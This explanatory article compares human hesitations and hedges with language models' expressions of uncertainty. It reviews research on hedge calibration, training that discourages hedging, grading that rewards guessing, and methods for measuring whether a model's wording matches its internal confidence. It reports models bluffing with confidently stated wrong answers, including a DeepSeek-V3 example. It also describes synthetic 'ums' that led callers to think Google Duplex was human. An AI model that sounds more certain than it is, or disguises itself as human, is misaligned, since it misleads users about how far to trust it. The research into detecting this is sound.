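Adults, like the children who met the forgetful puppet, pay less attention to hesitations they can explain in another way. Arnold's group told listeners that a speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it difficult to recognise everyday objects. These listeners no longer expected a hesitation to precede the unusual shape, because the speaker would find an apple hard to name too. Orena and White describe a similar result from a 2014 study, in which adults listening to non-native speakers did not use hesitations to predict what was coming.

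Listeners can sensibly discount a hesitation from someone who hesitates before most answers, right or wrong. Suppose a speaker answers 70% of questions correctly, and hesitates before 10% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Hearing a hesitation should lower the listener's estimate that the answer is correct from 70% to about 37%. Now suppose another speaker is just as accurate but has trouble finding words in general, and hesitates before 70% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A hesitation from this speaker should lower the estimate only to about 67%.

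Listeners do not always discount hesitations by the right amount. The American Scholar's *The Power of Um* calls the result for non-native speakers surprising, because rare words are even harder to retrieve in a second language. A foreign speaker's "uh" might therefore still be a useful clue that a rare word is coming, which listeners miss if they ignore it.

Listeners can also fail to discount a hesitation that noise could explain. In another of the group's experiments, construction noise came just before the speaker hesitated. Participants said afterwards that the noise must have been distracting, but their eye movements showed that they still expected the hard-to-name object. Arnold's group suggested that the noise may have come too close to the hesitation, within a second of it, for listeners to take it into account. Barr and Seyfeddinipur offer another explanation. In their view, a speaker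 who stops for a passing plane has no need to say "uh", because the reason for the delay is obvious, so an "uh" might have suggested to listeners that something else was wrong.

A listener who doesn't know why a speaker hesitated has to allow for several causes. In the example, a listener who thought the two speakers equally likely to be talking should put the chance of a correct answer at about 61% after a hesitation. That is a much weaker conclusion than the 37% justified if the first speaker were known to be talking.

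The experiments with edited and scripted speech suggest that people do not usually adopt this caution, and treat a hesitation as genuine unless they have a reason not to. They are therefore likely to read too much into the hesitations of an unfamiliar speaker who says "um" out of habit. Readers who assume that a language model's "I think" has the same cause it usually has in people may likewise conclude too much from it.

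Experience with a speaker can help listeners interpret hesitations. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics (2019) describes an experiment in which one group of Dutch listeners heard a speaker say "uh" before rare words such as "igloo", as people normally do, and another group heard a speaker say it before common words. The listeners kept track of where their speaker hesitated. But they heard the next word right after each "uh", so they could easily check what kind of word it had signaled. Someone who hears a hesitant answer to a factual question may never find out whether it was correct, and so has less chance to learn how reliable the speaker's hesitations are.

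### How accurate listeners are

Listeners could agree about how sure a speaker sounds and all be wrong. Researchers therefore test listeners' accuracy by comparing their judgements with the speaker's feeling of knowing or with what the speaker actually knows.

Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003) made the first comparison in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, using 60 clips from the filmed replies of the 20 Dutch adults. Half the clips showed answers and half showed "I don't know" replies. The clips left out the question, so observers could not judge by how hard it was. A third of the 120 observers saw and heard the clips, a third only heard them and a third watched them without sound. They rated from 1 to 7 how certain the speaker was of an answer or, for "I don't know" replies, how likely the speaker was to recognise the correct answer.

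All three groups gave higher ratings to replies from speakers with a strong feeling of knowing than to replies from speakers with a weak one. The average gap was 2.7 points for observers who had both sound and picture, 2.2 for sound alone and 1.5 for picture alone. Faces helped because unsure speakers moved their eyebrows, looked away or made odd expressions, although observers could also see how long a speaker took to start talking. Observers found answers easier to judge than "I don't know" replies. The gap was 2.6 points for answers and 1.7 for "I don't know" replies.

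These figures probably overstate listeners' accuracy in ordinary conversation, because Swerts and colleagues used only clips from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings. The replies in between would have been harder to tell apart.

Even a listener who could read a speaker's feeling of knowing perfectly would make mistakes about the facts. On the same seven-point scale, the speakers' average feeling of knowing was 6.55 when they answered correctly, 5.29 when they answered wrongly and 3.03 when they gave no answer. Their wrong answers were thus closer in feeling to their correct ones than to their admissions of ignorance. (The speakers were rating whether they would recognise the correct answer in a list, so some may have doubted their own answer but still expected to know the right one when they saw it.)

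Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, compared listeners' judgements with what speakers actually knew. They asked 106 people general information questions. Each person predicted whether they would later recognise the answers they had failed to recall. An observer who had watched the person try to answer also predicted this, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person. A multiple-choice test then showed that the people's own predictions were the most accurate, followed by the observers' and then the judges'.

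Observers therefore learned something by watching, but they could not see the fragments of an answer that came to the person's mind. Their predictions were related to whether the person gave a wrong answer or none, how plausible a wrong answer was, and how long the person took before giving no answer. Only the last of these involves timing, and a reader could judge the other two from a transcript.

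### Mistaking doubt for deceit

Listeners can misjudge why a speaker hesitated. Dishonesty is a possible cause, because a person who is making something up may also need time. Barr and Seyfeddinipur cite a 2002 study by Fox Tree in which hesitations affected how honest people thought a speaker was, how much difficulty the speaker seemed to be having, and how comfortable the speaker seemed with the topic. The participants overheard a conversation rather than taking part in it. Badaya, in a doctoral thesis on how people process hesitations, likewise lists both deception and uncertainty among the judgements that filled pauses influence.

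Suppose a witness says a car was "um, green". A listener who hears doubt will put less weight on the colour but may trust the rest of the account more, because the witness seems willing to show when they are unsure. A listener who hears deceit will put less weight on everything the witness says. Both treat the "um" as a sign of difficulty. But if the witness was simply trying to remember, the second listener misread the hesitation, even though the witness's uncertainty caused it and the two varied together.

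This kind of mistake undermines one benefit of showing doubt. Swerts and colleagues report Smith and Clark's argument that speakers show uncertainty partly to save face, since a wrong answer looks less foolish if the speaker never seemed sure of it. Speakers lose that protection if listeners suspect a lie, so those who expect suspicion have a reason to hide their hesitations.

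## What keeps hesitations informative and what shapes a model's hedges

Speakers cannot easily hide their doubts, because nobody can say an answer they have not yet thought of. When a fact is hard to retrieve, the search takes longer and the answer is more likely to be wrong. A listener can therefore infer doubt from the delay, whether or not the speaker wants to reveal it.

If the delay comes from the search itself, it should occur even when nobody is listening. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* cites an earlier study in which the time people took to answer trivia questions was related to their confidence even without an audience. In the paper's own experiments, pairs of people discussed a question on which one had stronger evidence than the other. The person with stronger evidence was the first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as their partner. But people who answered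 first tended to be more persuasive even when their evidence was weak, so someone who rushes a poorly supported answer can benefit from listeners' trust in quick answers.

### Speakers can leave out the "um"

This argument explains delays better than it explains "ums", because a speaker can also wait in silence. Clark and Fox Tree gathered evidence that people control their filled pauses. The recorded inaugural speeches of US presidents from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um". Lecturers at Columbia University averaged 3.23 filled pauses per minute in lectures and 5.18 in face-to-face interviews. Clark and Fox Tree's explanation is that a speaker who says "um" admits to being unprepared, which can undermine the speaker's authority on formal occasions.

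The Columbia lecturers suppressed "um" in their lectures, but they still paused more than in the interviews. People who spoke in time with a metronome produced 2.06 filled pauses per minute, compared with 8.98 when they spoke freely, although they made the same number of pauses. Clark and Fox Tree suggest that the delays could be attributed to the beat, so the speakers did not need to explain them. Alcohol also reduced filled pauses, which would be odd if "um" were an automatic result of trouble in speaking.

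In *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2023) review mixed evidence on this question and suggest that speakers hesitate both strategically and unconsciously, depending on the context.

Preparation can remove the delay as well as the "um." A president reading a speech does not need to search for the next word, and a person who has rehearsed a false claim can say it without pausing. A delay is hard to avoid only when the speaker has to find the answer on the spot.

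### Why people don't always claim to be certain

Hedges have no such connection to the search for an answer, since "I'm certain" is as easy to say as "I think". Biologists and economists use signalling theory to explain why anyone believes a signal that the sender could fake, and it suggests another reason for honesty. Some signals are physically hard to fake. A small toad, for example, cannot produce the deep croak of a large one. Other signals are easy to fake, but faking them can harm the sender if the deception is discovered.

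*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* applies this idea to speech by treating a confident statement as a bet on its truth. A speaker who sounds certain is more likely to be believed, but loses more reputation if the claim turns out to be false. Hedging reduces the possible loss, so listeners can learn something from how much a speaker is willing to risk.

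Suppose a speaker gains 1 point of reputation by being confidently right, loses 4 by being confidently wrong, and neither gains nor loses by hedging. Someone who is 90% sure gains 0.5 points on average by sounding certain (0.9 − 0.1 × 4), while someone who is 60% sure loses 1 point (0.6 − 0.4 × 4). Sounding certain raises a speaker's reputation on average only above 80% confidence, so listeners can infer that a speaker who sounds certain is probably at least that sure. Without the penalty, everyone would gain by sounding certain about everything, and listeners would learn nothing from it.

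Experiments suggest that people do impose such a penalty. Ulmer and colleagues review studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better. Listeners can impose the penalty only if they discover the error and remember who made it. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* adds that trusting confident people may be justified when they share the listener's goals, as on a hiring committee, but leaves listeners vulnerable to people who feign confidence, such as influencers selling sponsored products.

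People also hedge out of politeness, which may help the listener. In a tutoring study cited by Paige and colleagues, students solved more problems when their peer tutors hedged. People hedge more when an error would have serious consequences, as with financial decisions. Concern for their reputation discourages people from overstating their certainty, but does much less to stop them from understating it.

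### Why the same pressures do not apply to a model

A typical language model puts each token through the same number of steps, so "hockey" takes about as long to produce when it is barely the most likely option as when it is almost certain. The model always has probabilities for the next token, so the software can always pick a token and does not normally have to wait for an answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers is good evidence that the model was uncertain, but a user who asked once would have seen only one date, stated confidently.

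Hesitations are common in conversation, but the text that models learn from also contains few of them. Dinkar and colleagues note that speech-processing software often deletes them from transcripts, and written text mostly lacks them. Writers can also resolve a doubt by looking up the fact before they publish, so the hedges in finished text do not mark every point where the writer was once unsure.

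*Preserving Pragmatic Integrity*, an abstract on the University of Surrey's website, hypothesises that removing hesitations from training text makes models overconfident. It proposes to test this with transcripts of more than 700 long interviews from the Brazilian television programme *Roda Viva*. The researchers would compare original transcripts with cleaned ones to see how removing hesitations affects models' calibration and semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. The abstract reports no results.

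Restoring hesitations to transcripts may not be enough, partly because an interviewee's "um" reflects what the interviewee found difficult. A model trained on those transcripts could learn to predict where people hesitate without learning to hesitate where its own answers are uncertain. Similarly, a historian's written "probably" reflects gaps in the historian's evidence, which may not match the gaps in what the model has learned.

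Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of hedges and other confidence phrases varies between kinds of text, such as news articles, books and scientific papers. The phrases that were most common in these texts also tended to be common in models' answers. This suggests that models partly reproduce the habits of the writing they learned from, although the correlation was moderate and the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on those particular texts.

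Models also seem to have picked up deferential hedging. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings, such as an employee answering a boss. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty. The models' confidence phrases matched the correctness of their answers much better in some settings than in others.

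Paige and colleagues remark that models hedge "somewhat superficially", hedging where people would not and failing to hedge where people would. They base this on pilot trials with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, and give no figures. The claim is plausible because models learn to hedge from people's writing, but the trials are weak evidence about current models.

### Who pays for a model's false confidence

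A person who was confidently wrong may have to face the same listener again, a consequence that usually does not apply to a model. Users may trust the model less or switch to a competitor, but their loss of trust does not change how it answers unless the developer uses it in training.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the user can bear the consequences instead. In a game of 50 questions about capital cities, participants saw answers from a fictional AI agent called Marvin and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Each version of the game had 25 participants.

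When Marvin's phrases always matched the correctness of its answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and rose only to 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's phrases were now reliable. Five early cases of needless hedging had a less lasting effect, as accuracy was 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%.

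Participants therefore responded to false confidence, as they might have with a person. But only the participants lost points, both when they trusted a wrong answer and when they later misjudged Marvin's reliable phrases. Developers would need to build a penalty for false confidence into training to create the kind of incentive a human speaker has.

### Raters who dislike hedges

Some common training methods can discourage hedging. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. If raters dislike hedges, the reward model can learn to give hedged responses lower scores, and the language model can then learn to hedge less.

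Zhou and colleagues gave a publicly available reward model questions about capital cities, along with the openings of possible replies. Plain openings, such as "It's", scored an average of 4.03. Openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and those that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

They also examined the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). The raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedges and phrases like "I'm certain". In another of the experiments, participants relied on plain statements about as often as on explicitly confident ones.

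These differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged responses because they were less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. But the reward model penalised hedges even when the reply contained no answer to assess, so a language model trained on its scores would learn to avoid hedges whether or not they were warranted.

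Later research supports this. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and others that found a bias towards high certainty in both a reward model and a language model trained directly on people's preferences. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four openly available models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training than at the stage before.

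Moon measured the probabilities the models gave to their chosen options, not the wording of their answers. Training on preferences may therefore affect internal as well as expressed confidence. If both rise together, a model's unhedged statements could still match its internal confidence while becoming a worse guide to whether it is right.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Many benchmarks that developers use to compare models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked a hundred questions, and its best guess on each has a 20% chance of being right. If it always guesses, it can expect 20 points and 80 false answers. It could avoid the false answers by always abstaining, but it would then score 0.

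Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage bluffing when they optimise models for tests that give no credit for declining to answer. They compare the models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. People also learn outside school, where confident errors have consequences, but developers evaluate models mainly with exam-like tests.

This kind of grading discourages abstaining more than hedging. "I think it's hockey" can earn the same point as "hockey" if the grader counts it as an answer. The grading then doesn't penalize hedges, but it also doesn't reward the model for saving them for the answers it is least sure of.

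Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the average score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the average score for answering with 20% and 80% confidence.

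| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Score at 20% confidence | Score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

A penalty of 4 corresponds to a threshold of 80%, as in the example of the speaker's reputation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses this penalty to grade commercial systems that look up documents before answering. The systems were not told about the penalty, because the evaluation was meant to measure how readily they abstain in ordinary use.

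A model that is told the rule may still not follow it. Moon reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

Moon's own tests covered 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

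The extra line made abstaining more likely without making it depend on the threshold. An evaluator who looked only at the abstention rate would have mistaken this for caution. An evaluator could make the same mistake with hedges, because a prompt that asks a model to express doubt may produce more hedges without putting them on the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Long reasoning as a kind of hesitation

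The reasoning that many models write before answering, often called a reasoning trace, is the closest thing they have to a hesitation. A hard problem can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer, much as a hard search of memory causes both a delay and an error in people.

*U-Space* (2026) pooled results from three models and found that wrong answers followed longer traces on all four benchmarks. The median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for a correct one. But the lengths overlapped too much to reliably show whether a particular answer was uncertain.

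*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on a set of mathematics problems. Output length, used as a confidence score, had AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. It worked about as well for models without reasoning training (average AUROC 0.878) as for reasoning models (0.872), although earlier researchers had reported that length becomes a useful signal only after such training. The signal seems to depend instead on the task allowing answers to vary in length.

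Length also transferred worst to other benchmarks, with AUROCs falling by 0.079 to 0.220. A trace that is long for a simple sum may be short for a proof. To use length as a warning, a reader therefore needs to know how long that model's traces usually are on that kind of task, just as a listener needs to know how often a speaker usually says "um".

On some tasks, longer reasoning does not signal a likely error. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when their reasoning traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. The correlations between length and performance were weak, and statistically significant for only two models.

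*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that people tend to give up on hard problems, while reasoning models keep going. (It also found more hedges in the traces of wrong answers on one task, but no clear effect on another.) A person with no idea of an answer can quickly say "I don't know", whereas a model may write thousands of words and then guess.

Developers can also change the length of a model's reasoning through training or settings, for example to reduce costs, so the same length could mean something different from one version of a model to the next. A user who judges length by waiting time may mistake a delay from a busy server for longer reasoning.

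### Adding "ums" to synthetic speech

Designers of voice systems sometimes add hesitations to make the systems sound more natural. Dinkar and colleagues describe Google Duplex, a system announced in 2018 that made telephone calls on a user's behalf. Its "ums" and self-corrections helped convince people that they were talking to a human.

Listeners interpret synthetic hesitations much as they do human ones. Dinkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which delays and filled pauses made a system's answers to questions sound less certain. In another, synthetic speech sounded more confident without filled pauses and least confident with one in the middle of an utterance. An "um" that a designer adds only to make a system sound natural can therefore mislead listeners about how certain its answer is.

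An inserted "um" can be honest if something real triggers it. Dinkar and colleagues describe research on a robot that used filled pauses and other cues to gain time while the system decided on its next move. Such an "um" accurately signals a delay, although the delay may have nothing to do with doubt. They also suggest that voice systems could hesitate to express doubt when a mistake would be dangerous, such as when a user asks for medical advice. This would help only if the system hesitated more when its answer was less certain, rather than before every medical answer.

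### Building the missing link

Developers could create such a link in language models. Unlike a listener, who has to guess at a speaker's uncertainty from the outside, developers can estimate a model's internal confidence from its own calculations and then train its words to match. The training could penalise a mismatch, so the model would not need a reputation to protect.

Research supports both steps. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how a model's uncertainty changed as it reasoned through mathematical and logical tasks, and found that the pattern strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to reward models for stating confidence that matches their accuracy.

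Moon's results suggest that the hard part is making the link last. In one experiment, Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into a confidence score. A separate rule then withheld any answer that scored below the threshold. This guaranteed that raising the threshold would never lead to more questions being answered, which was not guaranteed when the models decided for themselves whether to answer.

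At a threshold of 50%, the rule also scored better than telling the models that they could abstain, if Moon had adjusted the confidence scores on the same kind of questions. But when Moon adjusted the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied the rule to another, the rule did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 75%. Moon also trained one model to decide when to answer, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on. Developers who build a link between a model's uncertainty and its words therefore need to test that link on questions and instructions that differ from those they used to build it.

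## How to compare a model's hedges with its internal uncertainty

To test whether a model's hedges follow its uncertainty, an evaluator needs two numbers for each claim: how sure the model is and how sure it sounds. Most published tests obtain and compare them in five steps:

1. Choose questions on which the model's confidence is likely to vary.
2. Collect answers, allowing the model to hedge.
3. Estimate the model's internal confidence in each claim.
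4. Score how sure each claim sounds, which gives its decisiveness.
5. Compare the two numbers across all the answers.

Suppose a model writes "It is highly likely that the Stanley Cup is a hockey trophy." The evaluator asks the same question ten more times, and four of the new answers contradict the sentence by naming another sport. The model's internal confidence is then 0.6. If readers take "highly likely" to mean about 90%, the sentence's decisiveness is 0.9. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between the two:

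1 − |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.7

A perfect match scores 1. If an answer makes several claims, the evaluator averages the gaps and subtracts the average from 1. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so a sentence with a decisiveness of 0.3 would also score 0.7, although it sounds too doubtful rather than too sure. Evaluators should also record which number was larger.

### Choosing questions and collecting answers

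The questions need to range from easy to hard so that the model's internal uncertainty varies. Yona and colleagues used PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, and a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They left out ambiguous questions. If someone asks who won the World Cup without naming a year or a sport, a model's answers may differ because the question is unclear rather than because the model is uncertain about the facts.

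The comparison does not require an answer key unless the evaluator also wants to measure factual calibration.

The instructions given to the model affect what the test measures. If the model is told only to answer in one sentence, the test measures the hedging that ordinary users will see. If it is also told to hedge when uncertain, the test measures how well it can hedge on request. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues compared five prompts and reported, for each model and set of questions, the score of whichever prompt did best. This inflates the scores, because some prompts will do well on a given set by luck. An evaluator who wants the best prompt should choose it using one set of questions and report its score on another.

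Refusals contain no claim to score, so both teams excluded them. In the 2024 tests, refusals rose from 1% of answers under the plain prompt to 10% when the models were asked to hedge. If a model refuses when it is least sure, the faithfulness score leaves out the questions that would best test its hedges, so researchers should report the refusal rate with the score.

### Token probability

The most direct estimate of internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert the model's scores for the tokens that stand for the options in a multiple-choice question into probabilities that add up to 1. They use the probability of the option the model chose as its internal confidence.

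This takes only one run, but the evaluator must be able to see the probabilities, which commercial services usually hide (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*).

Free-form answers are harder to handle. "Hockey", "ice hockey" and "It's hockey" mean the same thing here, but each has its own probability. A model that is certain of the sport can therefore give a low probability to any one wording.

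Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used DeepConf to measure how strongly the model favours one next token over the others. They averaged the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, divided by 8 and capped the result at 1. The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. Five equally likely tokens give 0.20, while one token at 96% and four at 1% give only 0.46. They chose the divisor to suit the values they saw in early experiments, and a different divisor would change every faithfulness score.

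### Sampling consistency

Sampling consistency, the method in the hockey example, needs only the text of the model's answers. Yona and colleagues generate 20 further answers to each question, and a second model judges which contradict the original claim. Liu and colleagues instead ask whether each new answer supports the claim, and give half a point to answers that neither support nor contradict it. Liu and Cohan checked this kind of judgement on 300 examples and found it matched human labels 98% of the time.

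Small samples give rough estimates. When four of ten answers contradict a claim, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate of agreement runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. With eight contradictions in 20, it runs from 0.39 to 0.78. Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect of this noise, because the formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. If a model agreed with itself exactly 60% of the time and its wording conveyed exactly 60%, estimates from ten samples would still miss by 0.12 on average, and the model would score about 0.88 instead of 1.

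The estimate also depends on how the evaluator generates the answers. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so it appears certain of every answer. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable texts instead of drawing them at random, so the proportions they measured may not match how often a user would see each answer.

Long reasoning traces pose another problem, because two runs may take different routes and have no matching steps to compare. Gani and colleagues solve this by keeping everything before a given step fixed and generating ten continuations from that point. They measure internal confidence in the step as the share of continuations that agree with it. Because this takes a lot of compute, they test at most 20 steps per trace.

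### Semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, the evaluator groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all groups. Six answers of "hockey" and four of "lacrosse" give an entropy of 0.67. If the other four answers each named a different sport, it would be 1.23. The sampling consistency of "hockey" would be 0.6 in both cases.

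Semantic entropy therefore measures how scattered the answers to a question are, and it has the same value whichever answer the user receives. In the first case, it is 0.67 even if the user received "lacrosse", the less likely answer. Sampling consistency differs by answer and would be 0.4 for "lacrosse".

The evaluator can count answers using only their text, or weight each answer by its probability if token probabilities are available. Zhang and colleagues use probabilities and group the answers with a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Entropy is not on a scale from 0 to 1, so it cannot be used directly in the faithfulness formula. Zhang and colleagues test only whether confidence tends to fall as entropy rises.

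### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a larger model's activations, also called hidden states. Tao and colleagues describe probes that predict semantic entropy without repeated sampling. Other probes predict whether an answer is true, which makes them better for testing factual calibration.

Probes need access to the model's internals and, usually, training examples. Yona and colleagues (2026) note that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly, so one that works on trivia may fail on medical questions. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which may not affect the model's wording.

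Gani and colleagues' method, Recurrent Confidence Chain, uses hidden states to decide how much each token's probability counts towards a step's confidence, without training a separate probe. It then adds 40% of the step's confidence to 60% of the running confidence from earlier steps. If the running confidence was 0.5 and the new step scores 0.9, the result is 0.66. Doubt early in a trace therefore still lowers the running confidence, even if the next step looks easy.

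| Estimator | What the evaluator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities from one run | Agreement between answers in different words |
| Sampling consistency | The text of 10 to 20 extra answers | Unlikely alternatives that never come up |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, sometimes with probabilities | Which of the answers is doubtful |
| Probes | Activations and usually training examples | Doubt on unfamiliar kinds of question |

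### Why a model can be consistently wrong

If a model says "Sydney" every time it is asked for Australia's capital, its internal confidence measured by sampling consistency is 1. Asking again does not reveal the error, because all the answers come from the same trained model and share whatever mistake it learned. An unhedged "Sydney" therefore accurately reflects the model's internal confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

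*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's default answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for other errors.

Reasoning can make errors more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* switched reasoning on and off in two models, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match for both models on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but repeated sampling may expose fewer of those that remain.

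Sampled answers can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In a study by Ding that the same paper describes, reordering the options of multiple-choice questions reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Part of the earlier agreement had come from a preference for certain positions in the list. Evaluators can guard against this bias by shuffling the options between samples.

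Full agreement among sampled answers does not prove that a model has ruled out every alternative. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati, 2023) found that models usually answered questions with more than one valid answer consistently, but still assigned significant probability to other answers. Sampling can easily miss a less likely answer, since one with a 5% chance of appearing will be absent from 20 samples about 36% of the time.

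### Scoring how sure a sentence sounds

Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to a claim being true, judging only from the answer. A score of 0.5 means the claim sounds as likely to be false as true, and 0 means it sounds certainly false.

Human ratings are the natural standard, and many researchers rely on a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider that asked people what probability they attach to common phrases. The table compares some of its results with the average scores that a judge model gave to sentences containing the same phrases, as reported by Liu and Cohan. The range covers the middle half of people's answers.

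| Phrase | Median human rating | Middle half of ratings | Judge model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.90 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.71 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.33 |

The simplest way to score a model's answers is to look up each phrase in such a list. This takes little effort and anyone can check it, but Tao and colleagues point out that the survey covers only 18 phrases. A list has no entry for "if memory serves", and it doesn't show whether "I think" expresses doubt or politeness.

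Tao and colleagues collected a wider range of human ratings. They had four models write 40,000 uncertain answers, then paid people to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, five times each. To remove careless responses, they discarded ratings too far from the average for the level of confidence the answer was meant to express, which left only 12,762 of 50,000. This filter probably also removed some real disagreement between readers, which would make hedges look clearer than they are. The final test set contains 1,622 expressions, of which 988 express moderate confidence and only 64 high confidence.

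Most recent studies give a judge model a few scored examples, then have it score each sentence. Researchers check the judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. They report an ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and a rank correlation, which compares only their order. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

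| Judge | Type of text | Correlation with people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup from the 2024 paper, as retested by Liu and colleagues | Short answers | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues' setup | Short answers | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues' setup | Longer texts | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Gani and colleagues' setup | Short answers | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gani and colleagues' setup | Longer texts | 0.63 | 0.53 |

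The first row shows that small checks can mislead. Yona and colleagues compared their judge's average score for each phrase with the survey and found good agreement. But averages can look right even when scores for individual sentences are poor, because the errors cancel out.

The high figures for short answers in Gani and colleagues' test may also be inflated, because their instructions to the judge include scored examples of several phrases from the same survey that the test drew on. The figures for longer texts probably better reflect how the judge handles unfamiliar wording.

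A small model trained for the task may do better than a large general one. On Tao and colleagues' test set, the 2024 method with GPT-5 as judge was typically off by about 17 points out of 100, GPT-5 with simpler instructions by 14, and a small model trained on human ratings by about 7. Those ratings came from the same survey as the test set, which gave the small model an advantage it might not have elsewhere.

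### Letting the model's own usage define each phrase

All these methods assume that a model's hedges mean what a human reader would take them to mean. Liu and Cohan drop this assumption and define a phrase's "marker internal confidence" as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase in one kind of task. If a model writes "I think" in four sentences and its internal confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.7.

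A hedging phrase is included only if it is used at least ten times, and sentences with more than one hedge are discarded. Another model finds the phrases and merges those that are nearly the same. Sentences without a hedge form their own category, since leaving a hedge out can also be informative.

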